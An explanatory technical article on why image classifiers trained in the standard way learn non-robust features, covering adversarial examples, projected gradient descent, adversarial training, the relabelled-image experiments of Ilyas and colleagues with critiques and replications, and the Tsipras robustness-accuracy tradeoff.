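# Why standard training learns non-robust predictive features even when robust features are present

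## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of predictive feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A network trained in the usual way relies partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well on ordinary pictures but can be reversed by a change too small for a person to notice. Pictures also contain robust features, which survive the same change, so it is puzzling that networks don't learn to use only those. The best-known evidence that networks learn non-robust features is a 2019 experiment in which networks trained on images whose labels contradicted their visible content still classified ordinary images far above chance. Researchers disagree about how to interpret that result and about why standard training picks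 up non-robust features.

### How standard training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. It takes the pixel values $x$ of an image and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the true label $y$. *Standard training* looks for parameters that make the average loss over the $N$ training examples small:

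$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Standard training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest), moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. A network's *clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified, held-out test images that it labels correctly.

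Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 50,000 colour images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network's input is a list of 3,072 numbers.

The networks are mostly residual networks, or ResNets, which were introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). In a plain network, each layer transforms the output of the layer before it. In a residual network, a layer computes $F(x) + x$, where $x$ is now the layer's input and $F$ is the part it learns. The layer can leave its input unchanged by setting $F$ to zero, and, as *ResNet* (2025) explains, gradients can flow directly through the added connections. This made very deep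 networks practical. In 2015, a version with 110 layers mislabelled 6.43% of the CIFAR-10 test images in its best run.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input $\tilde{x}$ that is very close to a real input $x$ but that the network gets wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses essentially the same definition. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, an early image network, classified correctly, and searched for small changes that would make it predict "ostrich". With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the typical change per value was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

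On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise of that size has almost no effect, and noise about sixteen times larger still left about half of the digits correctly classified. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. They also found that many perturbations computed for one network fooled other networks, including some trained on a separate half of the data. This *transfer* is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of a single training run.

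A precise study of adversarial examples needs a limit on how much the adversary, meaning whoever or whatever chooses the change, can alter the input. The perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ in some norm, where $\varepsilon$ is called the *perturbation budget*. Two norms are common.

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, so every value could move by up to eight steps.
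- The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the paper behind the 2019 experiment, used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale.

An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, moves each by about 0.009, or a little over two brightness steps. An adversary could also use the whole budget to move a single value by half its range. The $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 brightness steps allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit, so robustness figures under the two budgets are not comparable.

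A linear classifier shows how such a small change can matter. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) consider a score $w^\top x$ and an adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$. The adversary can change the score by up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ by shifting every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If each of 3,072 weights has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, one pixel value shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them together shift it by nearly 1.

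### Projected gradient descent

A deep network has no comparably direct formula for the best perturbation, so the attacker has to search for it. Like training, the search uses the gradient of the loss, but it keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction $\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. This works well when the loss is close to linear within the budget, and less well otherwise.

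*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, projecting means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Under an $\ell_2$ budget it means shrinking the perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it has grown longer, and the steps follow the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer $t$ lowers the loss for label $t$ instead of raising the loss for $y$. Ilyas and colleagues built their relabelled training images in this targeted way, with 100 steps of size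 0.1.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. For each of several images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based searches do not miss much. *Robust accuracy* is accuracy on test inputs that an adversary has perturbed within the budget. Researchers can only measure it against the attacks they try, so the true value is either the same as the measured value or lower.

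### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues defined the two kinds of feature exactly, for a problem with two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A *feature* is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. This definition is deliberately broad and includes both a measure of how furry an image looks and a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person.

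A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the true label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The average is again over $\mathcal{D}$, and the infimum gives the feature's worst case over perturbations within the budget. A *useful non-robust feature* is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

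To illustrate the definitions, suppose an "image" consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its label $y$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. The first number, $x_1$, equals $y$ in 90% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. The second, $x_2$, equals $0.1y$ in 95% of cases and $-0.1y$ in the rest, so it is a fainter signal than $x_1$ but is wrong less often. The adversary may change each number by up to 0.2. Scaled to variance one, the features are $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 10x_2$.

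The usefulness of $f_1$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and that of $f_2$ is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. The adversary pushes $x_1$ against the label by 0.2, which lowers the usefulness of $f_1$ to $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The same push on $x_2$ moves $f_2$ by 2 because of the scaling, which lowers its usefulness to $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$. So $f_1$ is robustly useful with $\gamma = 0.6$, while $f_2$ is useful but non-robust and points to the wrong label under attack.

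Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived the general rule for linear features $f(x) = a^\top x / \|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the data:

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The term $\|a\|_*$ is the furthest that a perturbation of size one can move $a^\top x$. A linear feature is fragile, then, when an adversary can move it a long way compared with how much it varies naturally. The ratio is 1 for $f_1$ and 10 for $f_2$. The formula also makes plain that robustness is relative to the budget: with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $f_2$ would keep a correlation of 0.4 and would count as robust. (Goh had an objection to the definition as well, since it also admits mixtures of a robust feature with a useless one.)

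### What each loss rewards

In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues a classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss for such a classifier is $-\mathbb{E}[y\,(b + \sum_f w_f f(x))]$. In the toy case the constant drops out, because the labels are balanced, and the standard loss becomes

$$-(0.8\,w_1 + 0.9\,w_2)$$

The standard training loss depends only on how useful the features are. If the weight vector may have length at most 1 (without a limit, the weights would grow forever), the loss is lowest at about $w_1 = 0.66$, $w_2 = 0.75$. The fragile feature gets the larger weight because it predicts the label better. Clean accuracy is 95%, but robust accuracy is zero because the score in favour of the true label is only 1.41 even when both features are right, and the adversary can subtract 1.63.

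*Adversarial training* replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For non-negative weights in the toy case, the loss is $-0.6\,w_1 + 1.1\,w_2$. Weight on $f_2$ now raises the loss, so the minimum puts all the weight on $f_1$. Clean accuracy falls to 90%, but robust accuracy is also 90%. With a real network, each training step runs PGD on the current batch, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images.

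The toy figures are not far from what happens in practice. Ilyas and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 in both ways and attacked it under two $\ell_2$ budgets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (ε = 0.5) | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 is harder to withstand. In 2017, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD at that budget.

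### Two questions

In the toy case, a non-robust feature raises clean accuracy from 90% to 95%, and the standard loss has no term that penalizes it. This is one explanation of why networks learn non-robust features, and it is mainly a claim that the data contains such features and that they carry information about the label.

This does not explain why a network would learn non-robust features when robust features would also fit the data. If we change the toy case so that $x_1$ always equals $y$, a classifier that uses $f_1$ alone has 100% clean and robust accuracy, and $f_2$ adds nothing. The standard loss, now $-(w_1 + 0.9\,w_2)$, still has its minimum at about $w_1 = 0.74$, $w_2 = 0.67$. That classifier is also perfect on clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero. A loss that only counted mistakes would rate the two classifiers equally, so the preference for the non-robust one comes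 from how training scores and limits its solutions. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar two-dimensional problem in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one is also perfectly robust. Standard losses lead to a non-robust classifier, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. An explanation therefore has to concern the loss, the algorithm or the network, for instance whether training favours whatever is easiest to learn.

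On real images the two questions are hard to separate, because nobody knows how well the robust features of CIFAR-10 could do on their own. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about four points. That accuracy may depend on information that only non-robust features carry. But Mądry and colleagues also found that resisting strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying clean images does, so part of the loss may come from the difficulty of learning a robust rule rather than from a shortage of robust features.

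## Training on images whose labels contradict their visible content

On ordinary images, robust and non-robust features mostly indicate the same class. A photograph of a frog has a frog's outline and whatever faint patterns tend to accompany the label "frog". A network's clean accuracy therefore does not show which kind of feature it uses. To separate the two, Ilyas and colleagues made training images in which they indicate different classes, trained new networks on only those images, and tested the networks on ordinary ones.

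### How Ilyas and colleagues built the two sets

Both sets start from the CIFAR-10 training images and a ResNet-50 already trained on them in the standard way. This *source network* only supplies the perturbations. The construction has three steps for each image $x$ with true label $y$.

1. Choose a target class $t$. For the *random-label set*, draw $t$ at random from all ten classes. For the *shifted-label set*, take the next class in the dataset's numbering, $t = (y+1) \bmod 10$. Every bird then has the target "cat", and every deer has the target "dog".
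2. Search within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for the image that gives the source network the lowest loss on label $t$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le 0.5} L(\theta_{\text{source}}, x', t)$$

3. Put the pair $(x_{\text{adv}}, t)$ in the new training set, and leave out the original image and its label.

The search in the second step uses targeted PGD. It runs for 100 steps, but five in a straight line would be enough to reach the edge of the allowed region, leaving plenty of steps to find better points along that edge.

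A new, randomly initialised network is then trained in the standard way on the relabelled set. All of its training images are perturbed, but it is tested on the unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images with their true labels.

To a person, both training sets look like CIFAR-10 with the wrong labels. In the random-label set the labels seem to be noise. In the shifted-label set they look like a systematic mistake, as if someone had moved every class name along by one place. (About one image in ten in the random-label set keeps its true label, because the draw includes the true class. Without those images, a frog's outline would be weak evidence against the label "frog", and the labels would no longer be independent of the visible content.)

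A perturbation this small cannot do much to the robust features, which still point to $y$. But the source network now confidently assigns the image to $t$, so some of the non-robust features it uses must have changed sides. Ilyas and colleagues were aiming for these correlations:

| Kind of feature | With the label in the random-label set | With the label in the shifted-label set | With the true label on clean images |
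|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, non-robust | positive | positive | positive |
| Robust | about zero | negative | positive |

The construction only approximates this pattern because nobody can list the features of a real photograph and set them individually. Instead, it uses the source network as a proxy for the data's non-robust features.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

The new networks did far better on clean test images than their training labels would lead anyone to expect:

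| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the large ImageNet photo collection. Ilyas and colleagues sorted it into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and insect. They used an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, again with 100 steps of length 0.1. This budget is larger than the 0.5 used for CIFAR-10, but the images have many more pixels. At the customary 224 by 224 pixels, spreading the budget evenly changes each value by about 0.008, slightly less than on CIFAR-10.

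The Restricted ImageNet percentages should be interpreted carefully because the nine classes are very uneven. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes included in the dataset. If each original class supplies equally many test images, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither relabelled training set favours that answer, since the random-label set uses all nine labels equally often and the shifted-label set gives all the dog photographs some other label. But overall accuracy still depends heavily on how well a network classifies dog images. CIFAR-10 allows a cleaner comparison because its ten classes are equal in size.

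### Robust features can leak into the random-label set

The random-label result has the higher accuracy of the two, and its labels seem to be noise, but robust features could still contribute to that accuracy. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a single feature that is $1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, which is certainly robust to a perturbation budget of 0.1. Random labels make the feature's correlation with the label zero. If the attack then moves the feature by the full 0.1 towards the random target, its correlation with the training label rises to 0.1.

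A correlation of 0.1 is nearly negligible on the training images, where the sign of the feature still matches the label only half the time. But if a classifier has no other feature to use and gives this one a small positive weight, the sign of its score is always right on clean images, where the feature is at full strength, $1$ or $-1$. So a network could in principle get perfect clean accuracy by training on the random-label set and using only a robust feature that the attack had barely changed.

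Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of this happens on CIFAR-10. He trained a robust linear classifier and took its ten features, one for each class. Because they are linear, he could calculate their robustness directly instead of relying on an attack. He then trained a linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only those ten features, and tested it on clean images. Accuracy was 23.5% with the random-label set, well above the 10% expected from random guessing, and 6.81% with the shifted-label set, below chance.

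Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 63.3% for the random-label set. (The 88% may come from their Restricted ImageNet figure, which is 87.9%.) Leakage could therefore account for a larger part of the result than Goh's fraction suggests, since 23.5 is about 27% of 88 but 37% of 63.3. Neither fraction is an exact share, because guessing alone gives 10% accuracy and the contributions of two sources of evidence don't simply add up to a network's accuracy.

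Goh called his figure a weak lower bound, because a deep robust network has nonlinear features that could extract more. The figure could also be too high, because he certified robustness within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, while the attack that built the sets had a budget of 0.5. Some of his ten features may be robust only at the smaller radius. Either way, the 63.3% does not measure only what non-robust features can do on their own.

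### Two rules that fit the shifted-label set

Leakage has a different effect in the shifted-label set. If every cat now has the target "dog" and every dog the target "cat", the cat-and-dog feature has a correlation of $-1$ with the training label before the attack. The attack can move the feature by only 0.1, so the correlation becomes $-0.9$. A network that learns from this feature will associate cats with "dog" and dogs with "cat", and will misclassify clean images.

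The training set therefore fits two quite different rules:

- **The non-robust rule** gives the class to which the non-robust features point.
- **The shifted robust rule** gives the class that comes *after* the one to which the robust features point. It would label anything that looks like a bird "cat".

Both rules predict the training labels, so a new network can lower its training loss with either or with a mixture. On clean images, the rules give different answers. A clean bird has both the robust and the non-robust features of a bird, so the non-robust rule gives "bird" and the shifted robust rule gives "cat". Clean accuracy therefore shows which rule has more influence on the network's answers. This makes the 43.7% more informative than the 63.3%, because a network can't reach 43.7% through leaked robust features, which count against the true label.

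Ilyas and colleagues also scored the same network against the shifted labels, counting an answer as correct if it was the class after the true one. The network gave the true class for 43.7% of the clean test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. The other eight classes made up the remaining 40.1%, about 5% each on average, so the shifted class came up roughly three times as often as each of the others did on average. Some of that excess could be ordinary confusion between similar classes (deer and dogs are adjacent in the numbering), but it would also be expected if the network had partly learned the shifted robust rule.

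*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a case in which one network shows both rules. The training images were again perturbed pictures labelled with the class towards which the attack had pushed them. The attack pushed cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck", but this time the training set contained no pictures of cats. The trained network could still recognise clean cats, which it must have learned from pictures of something else with the perturbation for "cat". Clean frogs tended to be classified as "truck". Removing the cats had presumably removed the images labelled "frog", so the network had not learned to link a frog's non-robust features to that label, and it relied instead on the association between a frog's appearance and the label "truck".

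Engstrom and colleagues also used the shifted-label set to answer Goh's objection to the definition of non-robust features, which is that the "useful non-robust features" of CIFAR-10 could all be mixtures of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. If they were, the attack would flip only the useless part. A new network would learn nothing of value from that part and would associate the robust part with the wrong classes, so it would fail on clean images. Because it does not fail, the fragile part of the signal must carry some information about the true class.

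### Changing the source network

So far, it could still be that something about the procedure itself produces the result, such as the relabelling, or the presence of any small structured perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained source network. The budget was the same, and so was the choice of targets. The outcome for the shifted-label set reversed:

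| Source network | Answers matching the true label | Answers matching the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial training | 5.8% | 65.5% |

An adversarially trained network makes little use of non-robust features, so an attack on it leaves them mostly unchanged. The attack changes robust features instead, but a budget of 0.5 is too small to flip them. In most cases the source network's prediction doesn't even change. The resulting image looks like a bird, still has most of a bird's non-robust features, and is labeled "cat". The new network therefore learns the shifted robust rule, which is nearly the only one available.

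This control shows that small perturbations and shifted labels do not by themselves lead to accuracy on the true labels; the perturbation has to contain the right pattern. It also shows that new networks can learn the shifted robust rule. They could have learned it when the source network had standard training too, but mostly they didn't.

If the perturbations had no effect, a ResNet-50 would get about 95% rather than 65.5%, because training on unperturbed images with shifted labels is the ordinary CIFAR-10 task with the classes renamed. So even perturbations from a robust source interfere somewhat with learning the shifted robust rule.

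The result is similar on the random-label set, where using the adversarially trained source reduced clean accuracy from 63.3% to 25.2%. That is still well above chance. Leakage is a natural explanation, because an attack on a network that uses robust features will push those features towards the random target. The 25.2% is close to Goh's 23.5%, but the methods differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

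The control does not show whether the pattern in the perturbation comes from the photographs or from the source network. The new network may just be copying the source network's behaviour, a possibility that Eric Wallace raised with an experiment on images that a network had mislabelled.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation illustrates how two rules can compete inside one classifier and what determines which rule the classifier follows. The calculation is not a model of CIFAR-10.

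Suppose the true label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Each input has one robust coordinate, equal to $y$, and 3,072 weak coordinates, each equal to $0.02y$. The shifted label is $t = -y$, and the attack can move every coordinate by 0.04 towards $t$. After the attack,

- the robust coordinate is $y - 0.04y = 0.96y$, which is $-0.96t$;
- each weak coordinate is $0.02y - 0.04y = -0.02y$, which is $0.02t$.

The weak coordinates have changed sides and the robust one has not. Now train a very simple linear classifier whose weight on each coordinate is the mean of $t$ times that coordinate over the training set. The weight on the robust coordinate is $-0.96$, and the weight on each weak coordinate is $0.02$. On the training inputs the score is

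$$(-0.96)(-0.96t) + 3072 \times 0.02 \times 0.02t \approx 0.92t + 1.23t = 2.15t$$

so the classifier gets every training label right. The two parts of the score agree, and either would be enough alone. A clean input has $y$ in the robust coordinate and $0.02y$ in the others, and here the score is

$$-0.96y + 3072 \times 0.02 \times 0.02y \approx (-0.96 + 1.23)\,y = 0.27y$$

The parts now point to different classes. The weak coordinates have the larger total, so the classifier predicts the true class for every clean input, even though every training label was wrong.

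Next, make the weak coordinates half as large, $0.01y$, and halve the budget to 0.02. The same steps give weights of $-0.98$ and $0.01$. The classifier again fits the whole training set, but a clean input now scores

$$-0.98y + 3072 \times 0.01 \times 0.01y \approx (-0.98 + 0.31)\,y = -0.67y$$

and the classifier gives the shifted label every time. Halving the weak coordinates divides their contribution by four, because their size enters both the weight and the input. If the budget is always twice the size of a weak coordinate, the balance tips at a size of about 0.018. Nothing about the learning rule changed between the two cases.

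Random labels remove this competition. The mean of $t$ times each coordinate is then the distance the attack moved it, so all the weights equal 0.04 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The clean scores are about $2.50y$ and $0.63y$, so the classifier picks the true class both times. Even without the weak coordinates, the robust coordinate would contribute $0.04y$ or $0.02y$, so leakage alone would be enough for the classifier to be right. The example thus reproduces the ordering in the real experiment, where the random-label set gave higher accuracy but weaker evidence.

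The same averaging rule can also serve as the source. Trained on clean inputs, it has weights of $1$ and $0.02$. In the first case it gives an attacked input the score $0.96y - 1.23y = -0.27y$, so the attack succeeds. In the second case the score is $0.98y - 0.31y = 0.67y$, so the attack fails, as it often does against an adversarially trained network. In this toy setting, the new classifier recovers the true class exactly when the attack has fooled the source.

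Real networks don't follow such a simple rule. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the shifted-label experiment with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The attack fooled the source network 99.6% of the time, yet the new network matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The 43.7% against 16.2% result is therefore evidence that non-robust features *can* outweigh robust ones in standard training, but it does not show that they always do. The experiment also creates an artificial conflict between the two kinds of features, which agree in ordinary training data.

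Two theoretical papers derive the effect for more realistic networks. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* treats a network with one hidden layer and mutually orthogonal training samples. Under mild conditions, the decision boundary learned from perturbations matches the one learned from ordinary samples, except in certain regions. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* allows any data distribution but assumes a very wide two-layer network. It proves that a classifier trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled data. Neither setting covers a 50-layer residual network, and the experiments found less complete agreement.

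### Problems of measurement

Researchers can't choose the learning rate or decide when to stop training in the usual way here, by checking accuracy on a validation set held back from the training data. Held-back images from the shifted-label set also carry shifted labels, which both rules predict, so high validation accuracy doesn't show which rule the network has learned. For the random-label set, validation accuracy also doesn't show how much a network relies on leaked robust features.

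Ilyas and colleagues responded by reporting accuracy at the end of training instead of the best accuracy reached during training. This affects the control more than the main result. With the adversarially trained source, accuracy on the true labels declined as training continued, so the 25.2% and 5.8% are lower than the networks' best values. The decline makes sense for the shifted-label set, because a network that trains longer more closely fits labels that contradict nearly everything in the image.

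The choice of training settings raises the same difficulty. Ilyas and colleagues searched over three learning rates, two batch sizes, whether to lower the learning rate during training, and whether to use data augmentation (random changes such as flips and crops). They ended up with a learning rate of 0.01 with augmentation for the random-label set, and 0.1 without augmentation for the shifted-label set. A search guided by true test labels would tend to find settings that favour the non-robust rule, while one guided by relabelled images could find settings that favour either rule.

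As a partial safeguard, they also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set by Recht and colleagues with the same ten classes but a somewhat different distribution of images. The network trained on the shifted-label set reached 44%, practically the same as on the original test set, while the one trained on the random-label set dropped from 63.3% to 55%. Both did better than the usual relationship between accuracy on the two test sets would predict. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on peculiarities of the original 10,000 test images. This test can't rule out that the chosen settings favour the non-robust rule, because a network that had learned that rule would also use it on CIFAR-10.1.

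Replications by other groups help more with that worry. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, rebuilt both sets for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. They obtained 62.0% accuracy with the random-label set, close to the original figure, and 33.4% with the shifted-label set, about ten points lower than the original. Both are clearly above chance. The shifted-label figure seems more sensitive to the details of the attack and the training, as one would expect when two rules compete, so the original 43.7% shouldn't carry much weight as an exact value.

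The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied the random-label construction to five collections, including tissue slides, X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. They used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and 100 attack steps, and kept only images that the source network had classified correctly. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, because some classes are much more common than others. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for chance and 88.55% for a network trained on the original data. On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for chance. Accuracy was also well above chance on the other three collections, and remained so when they doubled the budget to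 8/255.

Mouton and colleagues attribute these scores to non-robust features alone. That claim is too strong for PathMNIST, because random targets let robust features leak in. Ruling out this leakage would require a shifted-label version. PneumoniaMNIST may be better evidence than it seems. It has only two classes, so if the random draw excluded the true class, every target was the other class. In that case the set was in effect a shifted-label set, and leakage could not have raised the score.

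## The view that non-robust features are real patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from the relabelled sets that ordinary images contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that networks learn these patterns because they help with classification, as ears and tails do. On this view, an attack that makes a network classify a frog as a truck adds to the image some of the faint patterns found in photographs of real trucks, and the network responds to them as it would in those photographs.

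Engstrom and colleagues explain why the relabelled sets count against the rival idea that a network's fragile directions are accidents of training, such as overfitting, and carry no information about new images. If the attack only exploited a feature that was useless on new images, a second network trained on the attacked images would learn the same useless feature and fail on the clean test set. If the rival idea were true, better networks with fewer such flaws would also become robust without special effort.

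They accept that some adversarial examples come from flaws in a network. They also accept that the data may not be the only cause, since some architectures might be able to learn a given non-robust feature while others cannot. But they hold that removing flaws won't make networks robust as long as useful non-robust features are available and nothing in training discourages using them.

### Why the loss favours any useful feature

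Suppose a two-class classifier already uses some robust features, and we add one more feature $f$ with a weight $w$ that starts at zero. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Its derivative at $w = 0$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,q(x,y)\; y f(x)\,\right]$$

where $q$ is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. The expectation is a correlation between the feature and the label in which the examples that the classifier gets wrong, or is unsure about, count most. If it is positive, gradient descent raises $w$. The perturbation budget does not appear in the formula, so two features with the same weighted correlation get the same push, however easily an adversary could reverse one of them.

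The formula also shows that if the robust features already gave nearly all the probability to the true label on every image, $q$ would be close to zero and there would be almost no push to use another feature. But if a classifier uses only one robust feature, and that feature is right in 95% of cases, it does best by giving the feature's answer a probability of 0.95. Its cross-entropy is then 0.199, the lowest that any weight on this feature can give. The average value of $q$ is still 0.095, so adding any feature that points to the right label, independently of the robust one, will reduce the loss.

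### One good feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, turned this situation into a data distribution simple enough to analyse exactly. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has one strong coordinate and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

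The weak coordinates are independent normal variables with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Let $p = 0.95$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 3072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, $\eta$ is about 0.054, and the sign of each weak coordinate matches the label only 52% of the time.

The average of the weak coordinates is far more reliable. It has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero, on the side of the true label. Its sign is therefore right with probability $\Phi(3)$, or 99.87%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The strong coordinate is right with probability 95%.

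Now suppose an adversary can change each coordinate by up to $2\eta$, about 0.108. Subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak coordinate changes its distribution from $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ to $\mathcal{N}(-\eta y, 1)$, the distribution for the other class. The average then predicts the correct label with probability $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%. The strong coordinate, at $1$ or $-1$, is too large for this adversary to flip.

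It might seem that a better classifier would avoid the problem, but here the most accurate classifier possible is fragile. It adds up the evidence from all the coordinates in the form of log-odds:

$$\text{score} = 2.94\,x_1 + 2\eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

The second term favours the true label by 18 on average, so it nearly always outweighs the first. This classifier is right on 99.95% of clean inputs, but on only about 0.6% after the adversary shifts the weak coordinates. Its cross-entropy is below 0.002, compared with 0.199 for the strong coordinate alone. More training data would not help, because the classifier is already the best rule for the true distribution.

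Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict affects every classifier on this distribution, including nonlinear ones. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then its robust accuracy against an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the bound on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate reaches it.

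To prove this, let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where $x_1$ is right, and $B$ its error rate on clean inputs where $x_1$ is wrong. The clean error is $pA + (1-p)B$. The attack makes the weak coordinates look like those of the wrong class. An attacked input whose $x_1$ is right therefore looks like a clean input from the other class whose $x_1$ is wrong, so the answer that is wrong for the clean input is correct for the attacked one. The robust accuracy is therefore $pB + (1-p)A$, which is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error. To withstand the attack, a classifier has to follow $x_1$ whenever it conflicts with the weak coordinates, but on clean data $x_1$ is wrong in all of those conflicts.

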